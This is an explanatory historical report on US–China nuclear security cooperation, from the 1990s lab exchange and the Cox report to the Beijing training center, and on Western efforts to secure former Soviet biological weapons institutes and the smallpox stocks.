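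The main project was a demonstration at the CIAE, about 45 kilometers southwest of Beijing, of how to protect and account for nuclear material. Di Capua dates the opening to 21 July 1998. Hecker places it in June, but Prindle's article, written shortly before the opening, also expected it in July. The demonstration system protected a vault-type room containing real nuclear material. China supplied the room, the material and the instruments for measuring it, and the United States supplied sensors, a computer that displayed entries and alarms, and accounting software.

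The demonstration was meant to show Chinese officials and nuclear managers how the parts worked as one system. For example, a guard who sees an alarm needs to know what the room should contain, and a clerk who finds something missing needs to know who has been inside. Scientists from the academy and the three American laboratories also wrote a primer on the subject in English and Chinese, and neither the demonstration nor the primer required anyone to discuss warheads.

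Late in 1998 the two sides planned to use one of the demonstrated techniques at a Chinese fuel fabrication plant, work on seismic monitoring with the institute that had earlier declined, and discuss how to verify a ban on producing material for bombs. The plant project would have tested whether the technique worked at a site that had to produce fuel every day.

It is unclear how much of this reached China's weapons sites. Hecker says he is not sure how much the defense complex adopted, because the Americans lost direct contact with it. But he later says that the cooperation as a whole, including the civilian work that followed, greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites. The first statement is better supported, because American teams in Russia had learned how much could go wrong after good equipment was installed, and no outsiders could check the sites in China.

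### The Cox committee's charges

The House of Representatives created the committee on 18 June 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*. Its original task, under the Republican chairman Christopher Cox, was to find out whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles, and it added the weapons laboratories to its inquiry only that October. The Arms Control Association's *The Cox Report* records that all nine members, five Republicans and four Democrats, approved the report. The public version, nearly 900 pages, appeared on 25 May 1999. According to the Stanford critique, 35 of those pages dealt with nuclear weapons.

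Only one of the committee's main charges was about the exchange:

| Charge | About the exchange? | Evidence in the public version |
|---|---|---|
| China stole design information on seven American warheads | No | An informant's document about one of them, the W-88 |
| China stole the design of the neutron bomb, which kills mainly by radiation | No | None that traced the design to an American source |
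| Academy managers used laboratory visits to gather intelligence and find scientists to target | Yes | The visits themselves, with no example of a secret passed |
| Two satellite companies gave China rocket expertise after failed launches | No | Technical advice that the companies had sent to China |

Di Capua (1999) quotes the committee's short case against the exchange in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program*. Official discussions were supposed to stay within arms control and accounting for nuclear material, but the committee pointed out that visitors could meet American weapons scientists outside the official meetings. It accused Chinese scientists of misleading the United States about their aims and complained that the government had never properly weighed the risks of such exchanges against the benefits.

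These were reasonable concerns. The counterintelligence briefings existed because the organizers shared the first concern. China carried out a test during Hecker's October 1994 visit without his knowledge, which lends some support to the second. But misleading a visitor about one's own program is different from stealing his secrets, and the committee gave no example of a secret that had leaked through the exchange.

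Most of the evidence of nuclear espionage came from one informant, who walked into a CIA office in Taiwan in 1995 with a classified Chinese document containing information about the W-88, the warhead on American Trident submarine missiles. The exchange program held its first workshop in 1996, so its workshops cannot have been the source of that information. The looser contacts of the 1980s and early 1990s are harder to rule out.

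The New York Times reported in March 1999 that China had stolen nuclear secrets from Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors charged him with moving large amounts of restricted information to an easily accessible computer, but not with giving it to China. He spent months in solitary confinement, pleaded guilty to one count and received an apology from the judge. Hecker still calls Lee's security violations egregious, but they had nothing to do with the exchange program.

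### What investigators found

A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah examined the damage for the Director of Central Intelligence. It concluded that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage, including at least basic design information on several modern American warheads, and that this had probably sped up its weapons work. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. Johnston and colleagues quote the panel as saying it could not separate the contribution of espionage from that of scientific contacts, publications, press leaks, declassified material and China's own research.

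The Jeremiah panel therefore supported the charge of espionage but not the Cox committee's claim that the stolen information put China's knowledge of warhead design on a par with America's. Its findings also contradicted China's denial. According to the Arms Control Association, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said on 27 May 1999 that China had never stolen nuclear secrets from any country. Lewis Franklin, a retired intelligence expert who wrote the Stanford chapter on missiles, thought the committee had exaggerated Chinese spying but still called the Chinese ambassador's similar denial "false and purposely misleading".

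In the Stanford critique's chapter on nuclear weapons, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky complained that the committee had not distinguished what China had stolen from what it could have read or worked out for itself, and had wrongly said that the United States never deployed a neutron bomb. His main technical argument was that stolen information would not let China field a new warhead without nuclear tests, which China had given up when it signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996.

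The argument from testing is weaker for information stolen before 1996, because Chinese scientists could have tried out anything useful they had learned from American designs in China's last tests, between 1992 and 1996. Hecker himself says that not enough is publicly known to assess how much the stolen information helped.

Another committee, led by former senator Warren Rudman, found that the Energy Department had a dismal record of resisting security measures. This supported the Cox committee's general complaint about the laboratories, though Rudman's group thought that others had presented possible damage as "probable disaster". The satellite charges had the most concrete outcome, since the companies Loral and Hughes later paid fines of $14 million and $32 million.

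Both the Cox committee and the Jeremiah panel wanted someone to weigh the costs and benefits of contacts with Chinese laboratories. Panofsky objected in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation* that the Cox committee had not tried to do so itself. The Jeremiah panel also warned against abandoning the contacts in the meantime, because they might help with safety and nonproliferation. According to Hecker, the government and Congress ignored this warning.

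### The collapse

China made the first cancellations. In February 1999 the institute that had run its nuclear tests postponed the seismic work, and the CIAE put off an American visit. Sha Zukang, the Foreign Ministry's arms control director, withdrew from a meeting at Sandia, saying that a Chinese official's presence at a weapons laboratory would inflame passions further. The Chinese government then cut off all contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years, while American agencies and Congress strongly discouraged the laboratories' scientists from seeking contact.

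The accusations also hurt the Chinese scientists at home. Hu told Hecker that Chinese media had spread the claim that the country's advances depended on espionage. Many people believed it and came to look down on the men who had built the bomb, and even some of the men's friends and relatives seemed to believe it. The government held a gala to honor the scientists.

The exchange did not resume, partly because the two sides could not agree on how to describe the earlier cooperation. In 2004 Hu said he wanted to work with Los Alamos again, but General Qian insisted on a letter from a senior American official stating that the cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who headed the American nuclear weapons agency, could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "mutually beneficial". Work with Chinese civilian institutes resumed, but the weapons academy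 mostly stayed out of it.

In 2014 the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang proposed restarting the laboratory exchanges with less sensitive activities, as Nextgov reported in *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions*. No similar program has followed. Russian weapons institutes kept working with the Chinese academy throughout, mainly on science relevant to nuclear weapons. Ending the American exchange therefore did not isolate the academy, and the United States lost one of its few views inside it.

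### Theft, learning and responsibility

Hecker concludes that China built its nuclear arsenal mainly through its own efforts. He accepts that spying helped China, as it has helped other countries, but thinks Americans exaggerate its importance because the story is politically convenient. He also believes that cooperation helped China become a responsible nuclear state. As a founder of the program he has a reputation to defend, but he toured the academy's laboratories and knew their directors.

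His explanation for China's success raises a problem for his defense of the exchange. He argues that Chinese scientists wanted to learn how Americans worked more than what they had built. They studied how American laboratories recruit people, combine experiments with computer models and stay connected to universities. The academy later rebuilt itself along American lines and opened its own graduate school. In October 1994 one of Hecker's colleagues gave a talk in China on maintaining a nuclear arsenal. If this kind of knowledge mattered most, contact with American laboratories may have helped the Chinese weapons program without anyone revealing a secret.

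The exchange program of 1995–1998 probably accounted for a small part of what Chinese weapons scientists learned from the West. Hecker gives more weight to the earlier visits and to the scientists who trained at Western institutions and returned to China. The United States had also published its methods for maintaining warheads. Closing the program did little to stop this learning, but it ended the work on protecting nuclear material in the weapons complex.

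The evidence that cooperation made China more responsible is mixed. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, signed the test ban and tightened its export controls, all of which Washington had wanted, but trade gave it another reason to. Pan writes that after a Chinese company sold ring magnets to Pakistan, Washington insisted in 1996 on stronger export controls before American companies could do nuclear business with China. American experts then advised on the regulations and offered training in enforcing them. The trade pressure probably did more than the experts to change Chinese policy, though the experts helped China carry it out.

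Later critics worried less about stolen designs than about technology China bought or received openly. In *Chinese Technology Transfer Challenges to U.S. Export Control Policy*, a speech given at Los Alamos, Ford (2018), then an assistant secretary of state, said Chinese policy was to remove the barriers between civilian and military industry. He put very little trust in promises to keep technology in civilian use. He also cited the 2016 indictment of a Chinese state nuclear company accused of illegally seeking American nuclear know-how.

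Ford was talking mainly about commercial technology, but his argument also applies to the two tracks of the laboratory exchange. Hecker reports that the weapons academy's facilities benefited from what the CIAE had learned from the Americans, so knowledge passed from the civilian side to the military one. For alarms and record-keeping, this was good for everyone, because theft from the weapons complex would do the most harm. Reactor technology passed along the same route could help China build better naval reactors, which was one of Washington's reasons for restricting nuclear exports in 2018.

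## The US–China Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security in Beijing

China's weapons academy stopped working with American laboratories after the Cox report of 1999 and never formally started again. Yet in 2016 the two countries opened a large training center near Beijing for the people who guard nuclear material. They worked through China's civilian nuclear organizations, which had less at stake in the dispute but also held much less weapons-usable material.

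### Starting again with civilian institutes

The weapons academy would not resume cooperation without a letter calling the earlier work legal and mutually beneficial, and Washington would not sign one. Civilian cooperation did not require the letter. According to *Technical Cooperation in U.S.–China Relations*, by the Sandia scientist Pregenzer (2011), an October 1997 agreement on peaceful uses of nuclear technology already allowed the two countries to cooperate on accounting, export controls and physical protection (the fences, alarms and guards around nuclear material).

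Persuading Chinese specialists that they faced a threat took longer. Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham signed an agreement with China on countering nuclear terrorism in January 2004, but Hecker recalls that his Chinese colleagues first told him nuclear terrorism was not a problem in China. They thought an attack was improbable and mostly a danger for other countries. They agreed that China should do more only after several visits and workshops, where the Americans described the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the nuclear material the Soviets had left at Semipalatinsk.

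The approach of the 2008 Beijing Olympics made the subject urgent. American laboratories and Chinese agencies improved security at 11 facilities near Olympic venues. Together, the facilities held about 7 million curies of radioactive material. Such material cannot produce a nuclear explosion, but terrorists could scatter it with ordinary explosives in a "dirty bomb". The two sides also removed thousands of radioactive sources from 13 other sites.

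In 2005 they had also returned to the China Institute of Atomic Energy, where they had set up a model vault in 1998. Pregenzer writes that they evaluated the protection of two facilities there and installed an outdoor field for testing sensors.

The restriction to civilian organizations applied only to the Chinese side, and the Americans still sent people from Los Alamos, Sandia and other laboratories. Hecker says his Chinese counterparts had explicit instructions not to use the term "lab-to-lab". Personal ties did extend beyond the civilian organizations, and Hecker partly credits Du Xiangwan, then the academy's deputy head, for the Olympic work.

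### From a summit pledge to a building

President Hu Jintao promised a nuclear security center at the first Nuclear Security Summit, held in Washington in April 2010. The two governments probably signed the founding memorandum in January 2011. The White House's *U.S., China Sign Agreement to Establish Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security* says that Energy Secretary Steven Chu and Chen Qiufa, chairman of the China Atomic Energy Authority, signed it, and that the governments announced it during Hu's state visit, which took place in January 2011. Kutchesfahani (2019), in *Do as I Say, and as I Do*, also dates the signing to that month. Sandia National Laboratories' *Chinese nuclear security center opens with help from Sandia Labs* gives 2010, which is probably the year of the summit pledge rather than the signing.

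Pregenzer, writing in 2011, did not expect construction of the center to begin before 2012, though experts from both countries were already working on the design. According to Hecker, builders finished the center in December 2015. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz and Vice Premier Ma Kai attended the opening on 18 March 2016, two weeks before the last of the four Nuclear Security Summits. The center is in Fangshan, a district on the edge of Beijing.

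Xinhua's *China-US nuclear security center goes online* (2016) quotes the head of the China Atomic Energy Authority as saying that the center could train about 2,000 people a year from China and other Asia-Pacific countries. The number actually trained there may be quite different. Xinhua also called the center the largest nuclear program to receive money directly from both governments, but neither its report nor the Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Secretary Moniz and Chinese Atomic Energy Authority Open New Nuclear ...* (2016) gave the cost. China was responsible for building the center and runs it, while the United States supplied equipment and helped with the courses.

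### What the center holds and teaches

*An Overview of the Collaboration between the China Atomic Energy Authority* (2016), by Yaegle, Marlow and other American and Chinese participants, gives the most detailed description of the center. The center has an exhibit hall for lectures and demonstrations, a dormitory, an analytical laboratory, a firing range, a simulated bunker and a mock nuclear processing plant.

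The mock plant is for teaching physical protection. Under Sandia's method, once an alarm goes off, intruders must need more time to reach the material and get away with it than the guards need to stop them. Suppose a vault door takes ten minutes to break open and the guards take six minutes to arrive. If the only sensor is on the fence, the guards arrive in time. If it is inside the vault, the alarm goes off only after the intruders have broken through the door, and the guards arrive too late. Trainees who have only seen the parts separately can easily miss how much the sensor's location matters. According to Pregenzer, the planners based the center's areas for testing security equipment largely on Sandia's own.

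The firing range and bunker are for training the guards who would respond to an alarm. The White House said they would practice with scenario-based exercises. Other courses deal with computer security and the protection of nuclear material in transit.

In the laboratory, trainees learn to measure and account for nuclear material. Destructive analysis uses up a small sample to determine exactly what it contains. Nondestructive analysis measures the radiation from an item without opening it, which is faster but less precise. Staff check the instruments for both methods against certified reference materials, which are samples of known composition. The laboratory also has a clean room for finding traces of nuclear material too small for ordinary methods to detect.

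| Organization | What it supplied |
|---|---|
| State Nuclear Security Technology Center, under the China Atomic Energy Authority | Construction, staff, operation and maintenance |
| National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Energy Department | Measuring instruments, certified reference materials, help with courses and early training |
| Sandia | Advice on the design, operation and testing of the mock plant's protection, and help with courses |
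| Pacific Northwest National Laboratory | Advice on the physical protection course and training for the center's instructors |
| Los Alamos and Oak Ridge | Equipment and expertise |
| Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the US Defense Department | Equipment and expertise |

### Teaching without entering the sites

In Russia, the Americans were paying to protect particular rooms of plutonium and wanted to see the result, but they often could not enter the buildings. At Fangshan, they helped equip a training center instead. Its mock plant has no plutonium stock to hide, and its layout reveals nothing about a real Chinese site. Chinese engineers can learn there how to find the weak point in a vault, then apply the lesson at their own sites without giving Americans access.

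This arrangement avoided most disputes over access, but it limited what Americans could check. In Russia, American auditors had been able to see how some sites used their new equipment. The center's American partners could check that its instruments worked, but they could not see how its graduates applied their training at their plants.

The Americans also had secrets to protect. American nuclear sites use the same Sandia method, so Chinese trainees learned how Americans judge their own defenses. This revealed much less than the results for a particular site would have, such as how long its doors would hold or how many guards would come. An intruder would need those details, but the method can be taught without them. The laboratory work also avoided weapons, since students could practice on reference samples.

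The Chinese partner, the China Atomic Energy Authority, was a civilian agency, but it also regulates the military nuclear sector. Its deputy director in 2016, Wang Yiren, was also deputy head of the state body for defense science and industry. American officials could hardly assume that what they taught would stay on the civilian side. Ford (2019) repeated his warning about civilian technology reaching the Chinese military in *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China*. But the spread of training in alarms and accounting to the military would have been welcome.

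### The military stocks

The main criticism of the center is that too little of its work reached China's military nuclear sector. Hui Zhang, the Harvard researcher who had earlier proposed restarting the laboratory exchanges, wrote in March 2016 that cooperation had made great progress everywhere except in that sector, which arguably mattered most. He noted that China's defense laboratories and facilities controlled most of its weapons-usable material and all its nuclear weapons, but had not formally taken part since the 1990s. Individuals from some of these institutions reportedly joined workshops. In a 2019 Pacific Forum article, Zhang argued that civilian cooperation would bring the military only limited indirect benefit as long as nobody knew what problems its own sites had.

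But a civilian center was the only kind on offer. Hecker considers it fortunate that the two countries found a mutually acceptable way to cooperate in the civilian sector after their weapons laboratories could not. If American officials had insisted in 2016 on including the weapons academy, there would probably have been no center. Civilian sites also posed risks. China was planning plants to extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel on a much larger scale, and the people guarding those plants would need training.

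But the reply doesn't explain as well why the military was missing. Zhang thought the obstacle was purely political. The Bush and Obama administrations both favored renewed contact between the laboratories, but neither would write the letter that the Chinese side wanted. Nothing about protecting plutonium made it impossible to include the military. Pregenzer had noted in 2011 that the center's facilities and the principles it taught would apply to military sites too, and proposed exchanging good practice on guarding weapons as a first step. The letter might not have been enough, though. The academy's former director, Hu Side, had told Hecker that he wanted joint work in basic science well beyond security. That would have been much harder to get through Congress.

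### Stanford's workshops

The weapons academy, which the government program could not reach, did talk to Americans during these years through Stanford University. Hecker had moved there in 2005, and in 2013 Stanford researchers began planning a program with Chinese nuclear experts. Their main partner was the academy's Center for Strategic Studies. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes six workshops between 2014 and 2019, all at Stanford's center at Peking University in Beijing. China had sharply restricted its participants' foreign travel after 2013, so the Americans did most of the traveling.

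American foundations, mainly MacArthur and Carnegie, paid for the program, with help until 2016 from a Pentagon-backed Naval Postgraduate School grant. The organizers had to find subjects that mattered and that both sides could discuss openly. They left out the design of security equipment, reasoning that China could by now build whatever it wanted. Participants instead asked what kinds of attack a country should prepare for, how well particular defenses would work, and where the two countries might act together. Leaving out equipment design also avoided most of the American worry about losing intellectual property.

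The first two workshops, in 2014 and 2016, covered nuclear and radiological terrorism. Participants produced three studies. A Chinese researcher wrote one on catching smuggled material at ports and in transit, and Americans wrote the other two, on searching wide areas and on nuclear forensics, which means tracing where seized material came from.

The next two workshops were exercises, mostly for younger specialists. In August 2016 participants invented dirty-bomb plots against a fictitious country, and in December 2017 they tested how well different arrangements of radiation detectors would stop some of those plots. Because the country was fictitious, nobody had to describe the defenses of a real Chinese or American city. The last two workshops, in 2018 and 2019, were about North Korea's nuclear program, including how inspectors might verify that it was giving up its weapons. China and the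 United States had a strong common interest in this subject, and it involved North Korea's secrets rather than their own.

The program also produced a collection of workshop briefings, a 2017 report on options for further cooperation and a series of conference talks. Brandt and Hecker list stronger relationships among its main results but admit that these are hard to measure. They point out that Chinese organizations kept attending, and that Chinese colleagues found new bureaucratic routes to continue when official policy seemed to block them. This is good evidence that the participants valued the meetings, but it is little help in judging whether any border post or storeroom became safer. The COVID-19 pandemic stopped the program in early 2020.

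### Did security improve?

The firmest evidence of improvement is the removal of bomb-grade uranium from several sites. In 2015, after cooperation with the United States, China finished converting one of its research reactors from bomb-grade uranium to a safer grade. China also took back bomb-grade fuel from a reactor in Ghana in 2017 and helped remove similar material from Nigeria the following year. These removals ended the risk of that uranium being stolen from those sites, but the fuel from Africa went to China, so its safety now depends on Chinese security.

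Kutchesfahani lists many other steps China took, though she relied mainly on China's own reports to the summits. In 2014 China declined to join a group of countries that promised to follow the IAEA's security guidance and accept outside reviews, because it worried about disclosing sensitive information. It joined in 2016. That year the government also published draft regulations that would set the first national standard for the attackers every site must be able to defeat. In August 2017, at China's invitation, the IAEA sent a team on a two-week advisory mission to review the country's nuclear security.

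Zhang (2016), in *China's Nuclear Security*, describes practice as well as rules, relying partly on interviews with Chinese nuclear experts, most of whom wanted to remain anonymous. He reports better equipment, more training and more unannounced inspections, and credits cooperation with the Energy Department for much of the improvement. But the legal basis for the security rules had not changed since before the 2001 attacks, and some managers doubted that stronger protection was worth the money. At some enrichment plants, guards had switched off the radiation detectors at the exits to make them last longer. Operators sometimes hid faults to keep a clean record. American auditors had found similar lapses in Russia.

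Zhang's account of a small plant for extracting plutonium shows how difficult it can be to keep track of the material, even with good instruments. After the plant ran for ten days from December 2010, staff found that a very high percentage of the material did not appear in the measurements. This need not mean theft, because plutonium sticks in pipes and every measurement has some error, but an insider could take a little at a time without being noticed. At a plant that processes 200 tons of spent fuel a year, measurements would typically be uncertain by about 1 percent of the plutonium, or 20 kilograms, which is enough for a bomb. Such a plant therefore also needs cameras, exit detectors and limits on who may enter.

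The center could help with much of this, but Zhang noted before it opened that Chinese rules did not require realistic mock attacks on working nuclear sites. The center would hold such exercises on its own grounds, where they would mainly train guards and not reveal an actual plant's weaknesses. In the United States, mock attacks on real sites have often exposed problems that other tests missed.

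Zhang's report was published the month the center opened, so it cannot measure the center's effect, and much of the progress he describes began earlier. No outside body has published anything for China like the American audits and site ratings in Russia, which were produced because Congress was paying for work at the sites and wanted to know what it had bought. There is good reason to think that cooperation helped the civilian sector. The evidence that it helped the military sector is mostly Hecker's judgment, and he is unsure how much the military sites adopted.

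### After official contact stopped

At the 2016 summit the two governments agreed to hold an annual dialogue on nuclear security, and they met in 2016, 2017 and 2018. In October 2018 the United States tightened its rules on nuclear exports to China, and by September 2019 Kutchesfahani could not tell whether there would be a fourth meeting.

The center outlasted the official dialogue because China had always run it. A program that depended on American staff or yearly American payments would probably have stopped when relations worsened, as work at some Russian sites did in 2014, leaving fences half built. In a 2026 commentary for the non-profit NTI, Thorpe writes that the center trains people from across the Asia-Pacific in testing equipment, detecting intruders, responding to attacks and stopping smugglers. He thinks the two governments would find it exceedingly difficult to build anything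 similar today.

The remaining exchange between the two countries is a Track II dialogue, in which experts meet without formally representing their governments. It has met several times since 2018. NTI organizes it with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and the State Nuclear Security Technology Center, which runs the Beijing center. Because NTI is a private group and the technology center belongs to the Chinese state, the meetings are closer to official contact for Beijing than for Washington.

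The most recent meeting, held at the center on 28 and 29 July 2026, covered artificial intelligence (AI) in nuclear security, protection for new kinds of reactor, and international rules. Participants discussed using AI to devise more realistic attack scenarios for training and to track material in transit, and they worried about AI-driven cyberattacks and staff who trust the software too much. According to Thorpe, they agreed that people must stay involved in every decision an AI system supports inside a nuclear facility, and that the IAEA needs the money and authority to govern such uses. They also thought that small modular reactors, which manufacturers hope to build cheaply in factories, would need extra protection, the cost of which would cancel much of the saving.

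Both delegations said firmly that nuclear facilities should always be off limits to military attack. They also wanted to help shape the 2027 review of the amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, the only binding treaty on guarding such material. The participants could agree on these positions without revealing anything about their own countries' storerooms, and the positions do not commit either government. The published accounts of the meeting do not mention the military stocks.

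## Former Soviet biological weapons institutes and the smallpox stores

The Soviet Union hid much of its biological weapons program inside institutes that also did ordinary medical research. After the country collapsed, Western governments paid the institutes' scientists to do peaceful work and helped the institutes secure their pathogens. An American engineer could install an alarm in a plutonium store without teaching anyone about warheads, but peaceful work in biology used many of the same skills as making weapons.

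The Soviet biological weapons program began in 1928, according to CISSM (2013), a University of Maryland research center. Moscow signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans making and stockpiling such weapons, but secretly kept developing them and set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, as cover. Biopreparat's former deputy chief, who had moved to the United States, estimated that the complex had about 50 institutes and 60,000 staff by the late 1980s (GAO, *Biological Weapons*, 2000). The institutes worked on diseases including smallpox, anthrax and plague. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. President Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992 and promised that Russia would comply with the Convention.

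### Paying weapons scientists to do other work

By the late 1990s the institutes were short of money. The annual budget of the microbiology center at Obolensk fell from about $25 million in 1991 to $2.5 million in 1999, and senior scientists at the institutes earned $40 to $80 a month. U.S. officials feared that Iran or a terrorist group would hire them.

In November 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow to give nuclear, chemical and biological weapons scientists peaceful research. By May 2001 Congress had appropriated $227 million for this center and a similar one in Ukraine, according to GAO. Biology received a small share. From 1994 through 1999 the United States put about $8.5 million, some of it from the Nunn–Lugar program, into 61 of the Moscow center's biotechnology projects, including research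 on vaccines and environmental cleanup.

A separate Energy Department program spent $11.7 million on 53 biotechnology projects that were supposed to lead to commercial products, but none had done so by 1999. Only about 37 percent of the program's money reached the institutes, and American laboratories and companies received the rest.

The two programs paid more than 2,200 people, including at least 745 senior weapons scientists, or roughly 15 percent of the 5,000 thought to pose a serious risk. It is hard to tell how many would otherwise have sold their skills. Officials at three of the six institutes the auditors visited said they had turned down questionable offers from countries of concern because of a promise to the Americans, though they had an obvious reason to say this to a government that was paying them. State and Defense Department officials claimed that the programs had kept Iran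 and others away from more than 15 institutes, but their evidence was classified.

In 2000 the United States planned to spend about $220 million over five years. Around half would go to civilian research, $40 million to safety and security, $39 million to dismantling weapons facilities, and $36 million to joint research on dangerous pathogens, which was meant to improve American defenses. Several Defense Department officials thought the former Soviet scientists were at least 20 years ahead of the United States in understanding biological weapons. In the nuclear exchanges, American officials had worried mainly about what the other side might learn, but here they also hoped to learn from the other side.

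### Screening the projects

Before receiving American money, an institute had to pledge not to do offensive research or help other countries or groups obtain weapons. Several agencies then reviewed each proposal for scientific merit, policy implications and possible misuse. They could fund it, change it to reduce the risk, or reject it. The Energy Department refused new projects that reviewers rated as high risk. Reviews often took many months because there were too few staff for the growing number of proposals.

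The Moscow center paid money directly into scientists' own bank accounts so that their institutes could not divert it. The center's managers checked each project's paperwork every quarter and withheld the institute's overhead payment until a final audit. A scientist from the United States or another country worked with each team and usually met its leaders at least once a year.

For the most sensitive research, the Defense Department wanted an American scientist to live at the institute and work beside the Russians in the laboratory, at a cost of about $250,000 a year. By the spring of 2000 Russia had not agreed, and the department said it would not fund those projects without an agreement.

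These controls could give reasonable assurance that a team was doing the approved vaccine research, but they could not prevent its members from misusing their skills afterwards. A vaccine plant can use the same equipment as a weapons plant, and much research on dangerous pathogens is dual-use. The nearest equivalents to the nuclear program's fences and alarms were freezer locks and air filters, but installing those would not have kept several thousand biologists employed, so the program had to pay them to do biological research.

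State and Defense officials agreed with GAO that American support could preserve Russia's ability to make biological weapons. Biopreparat's former deputy chief thought its leaders tolerated foreign funding because the money kept the institutes intact when Russia could not pay for them. American funding might also let Russia spend its own money on institutes that Americans could not visit.

The departments nevertheless argued that "the benefits far outweigh the remaining risks", according to the Acronym Institute (2000). Floyd Spence, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, warned of unintended consequences for national security. The departments had the stronger case on civilian research, because the scientists already knew how to make weapons and a vaccine project would teach them little more. Their case was weaker for new research on dangerous pathogens, which was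 supposed to produce knowledge that nobody yet had.

### Locking up the germs

Vector, a virology center at Koltsovo in Siberia, held more than 15,000 viral strains, including smallpox and Ebola. The institute at Obolensk kept about 2,000 microorganisms, some of them genetically engineered. The Defense Department agreed to improve security at both, at an initial cost of $1 million to $1.5 million each. The first phase covered fences, sensors, cameras, safer laboratories and guard training, with better records of the collections to follow.

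The planners borrowed the nuclear formula of protection, control and accounting, but accounting is much less reliable for germs. Dried anthrax spores fit in a vial the size of a thumbnail, and X-ray machines do not detect them. Germs also multiply, so a thief can take a trace, leave every vial in place and grow more elsewhere. Pathogen security therefore depends more on who has access to the laboratory than plutonium security does.

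Dismantling a factory avoids this problem and does not teach anyone anything useful. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, the United States spent $4 million to remove the equipment from the world's largest anthrax production plant. The Defense Department hoped to do the same in Russia, but as of early 2000 the Russian government had not signed the necessary agreement.

### The visits that failed

Russia's Ministry of Defense kept at least four former biological weapons institutes that it would not let Americans enter. The United States and Britain had tried to gain access through a program of mutual visits. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all of them, describes the visits in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). He is the best public witness, though he was an official of one of the governments involved.

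The process began in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Under pressure from London and Washington, President Gorbachev invited a joint team to visit four institutes in January 1991. Negotiating the visit took so long that the Soviet authorities had time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, the hosts cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted to smallpox research, but senior officials then contradicted them.

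Moscow wanted to inspect American sites in return. In December 1991 a Soviet team saw old storage bunkers and derelict production equipment from the American weapons program, which had ended in 1969. The visitors claimed that the United States was keeping this capability in reserve.

In September 1992 the three governments agreed on formal rules. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Russia would allow visits to non-military biological sites at any time, and that visitors could take samples, conduct interviews and make recordings. The governments left military sites to a working group. A State Department statement republished by the Federation of American Scientists said that visits to those sites would be reciprocal.

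The first step was a Russian inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute that November. American and British observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators looked on. Visits to four other sites followed in October 1993 and January 1994. In Hansard, the official record of Parliament, British ministers gave the total as five sites in 1994 and four in 1999, probably because only the first total included the inquiry.

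Two of the four sites shared their grounds with other organizations. Russia treated the neighbors as separate sites, so the visitors could enter them only by giving up visits elsewhere. The visitors still found hardened factory buildings and stricter containment than the sites' current work required. Kelly thinks these findings confirmed Western intelligence about the Soviet program, though they did not supply a "smoking gun".

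The return visits caused lasting anger in the American drug industry. In February 1994 Russian teams went to two sites owned by the drug company Pfizer, which feared for its commercial secrets and let them in only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. In the nuclear test experiment of 1988 each government had opened its own test site, but the American government had no right to trade a private company's secrets. Kelly writes that the industry's anger contributed to the American decision in July 2001 to reject a draft agreement for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention.

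In April 1994 the Americans and British gave Russia confidential accounts of their own past weapons programs. The account Russia gave of its program that October fell well short of what they expected. The talks then faded as other business with Moscow took priority, and ended with a letter from Russia's foreign minister in April 1996 that Washington never answered. Kelly puts most of the blame on Russian concealment, but the unanswered letter suggests that the West had also lost interest.

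No agreed measurement distinguishes a vaccine factory from a weapons factory that is temporarily making vaccine, so no instrument could have settled the dispute the way an information barrier might settle one about a warhead. The visitors had to rely on what their hosts showed and told them. The rules let hosts restrict access to protect legitimate secrets, an approach called managed access, but Kelly found that misusing it created more suspicion.

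Grants gave access to many more institutes than inspections did. By 1999 American programs had gained some access to more than 30 institutes, and the Defense Department told Congress that this gave it "high confidence" that Vector and Obolensk were not doing offensive work. But Kelly says that such programs rarely revealed anything about the past or convincingly proved compliance. Both judgments may be right, since a scientist who visits regularly to discuss a vaccine can see what a laboratory is doing now but has little reason to ask what it did in 1985.

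In April 2002 the Bush administration declined to certify that Russia was obeying the Convention, which hampered the Nunn–Lugar aid program, according to *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002).

### Inspecting the smallpox stores

The World Health Organization (WHO) confirmed in 1980 that smallpox had been eradicated, and two laboratories still hold official stocks of the live virus. One is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, and the other is at Vector. In 2007 the WHO's governing assembly required inspections of both every two years. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists the reports, which the organization publishes after removing sensitive scientific and security details:

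| Round | Atlanta | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | March 2009 | November–December 2009 |
| 2 | May 2012 | October 2012 |
| 3 | May 2015 | December 2014 |
| 4 | May 2017 | October 2016 |
| 5 | May 2019 | January–February 2019 |
| 6 | May 2022 | None listed |
| 7 | May 2024 | October 2023 |
| 8 | April–May 2026 | November 2025 |

The inspections have often fallen behind the two-year schedule. The longest gap, at Vector, lasted more than four and a half years and included the worst of the COVID-19 pandemic, which may explain part of it. An explosion occurred at Vector in September 2019, early in that gap and four years before the next listed inspection. The Moscow Times (2019) quoted the institute as saying that nobody was working with biological materials in the building.

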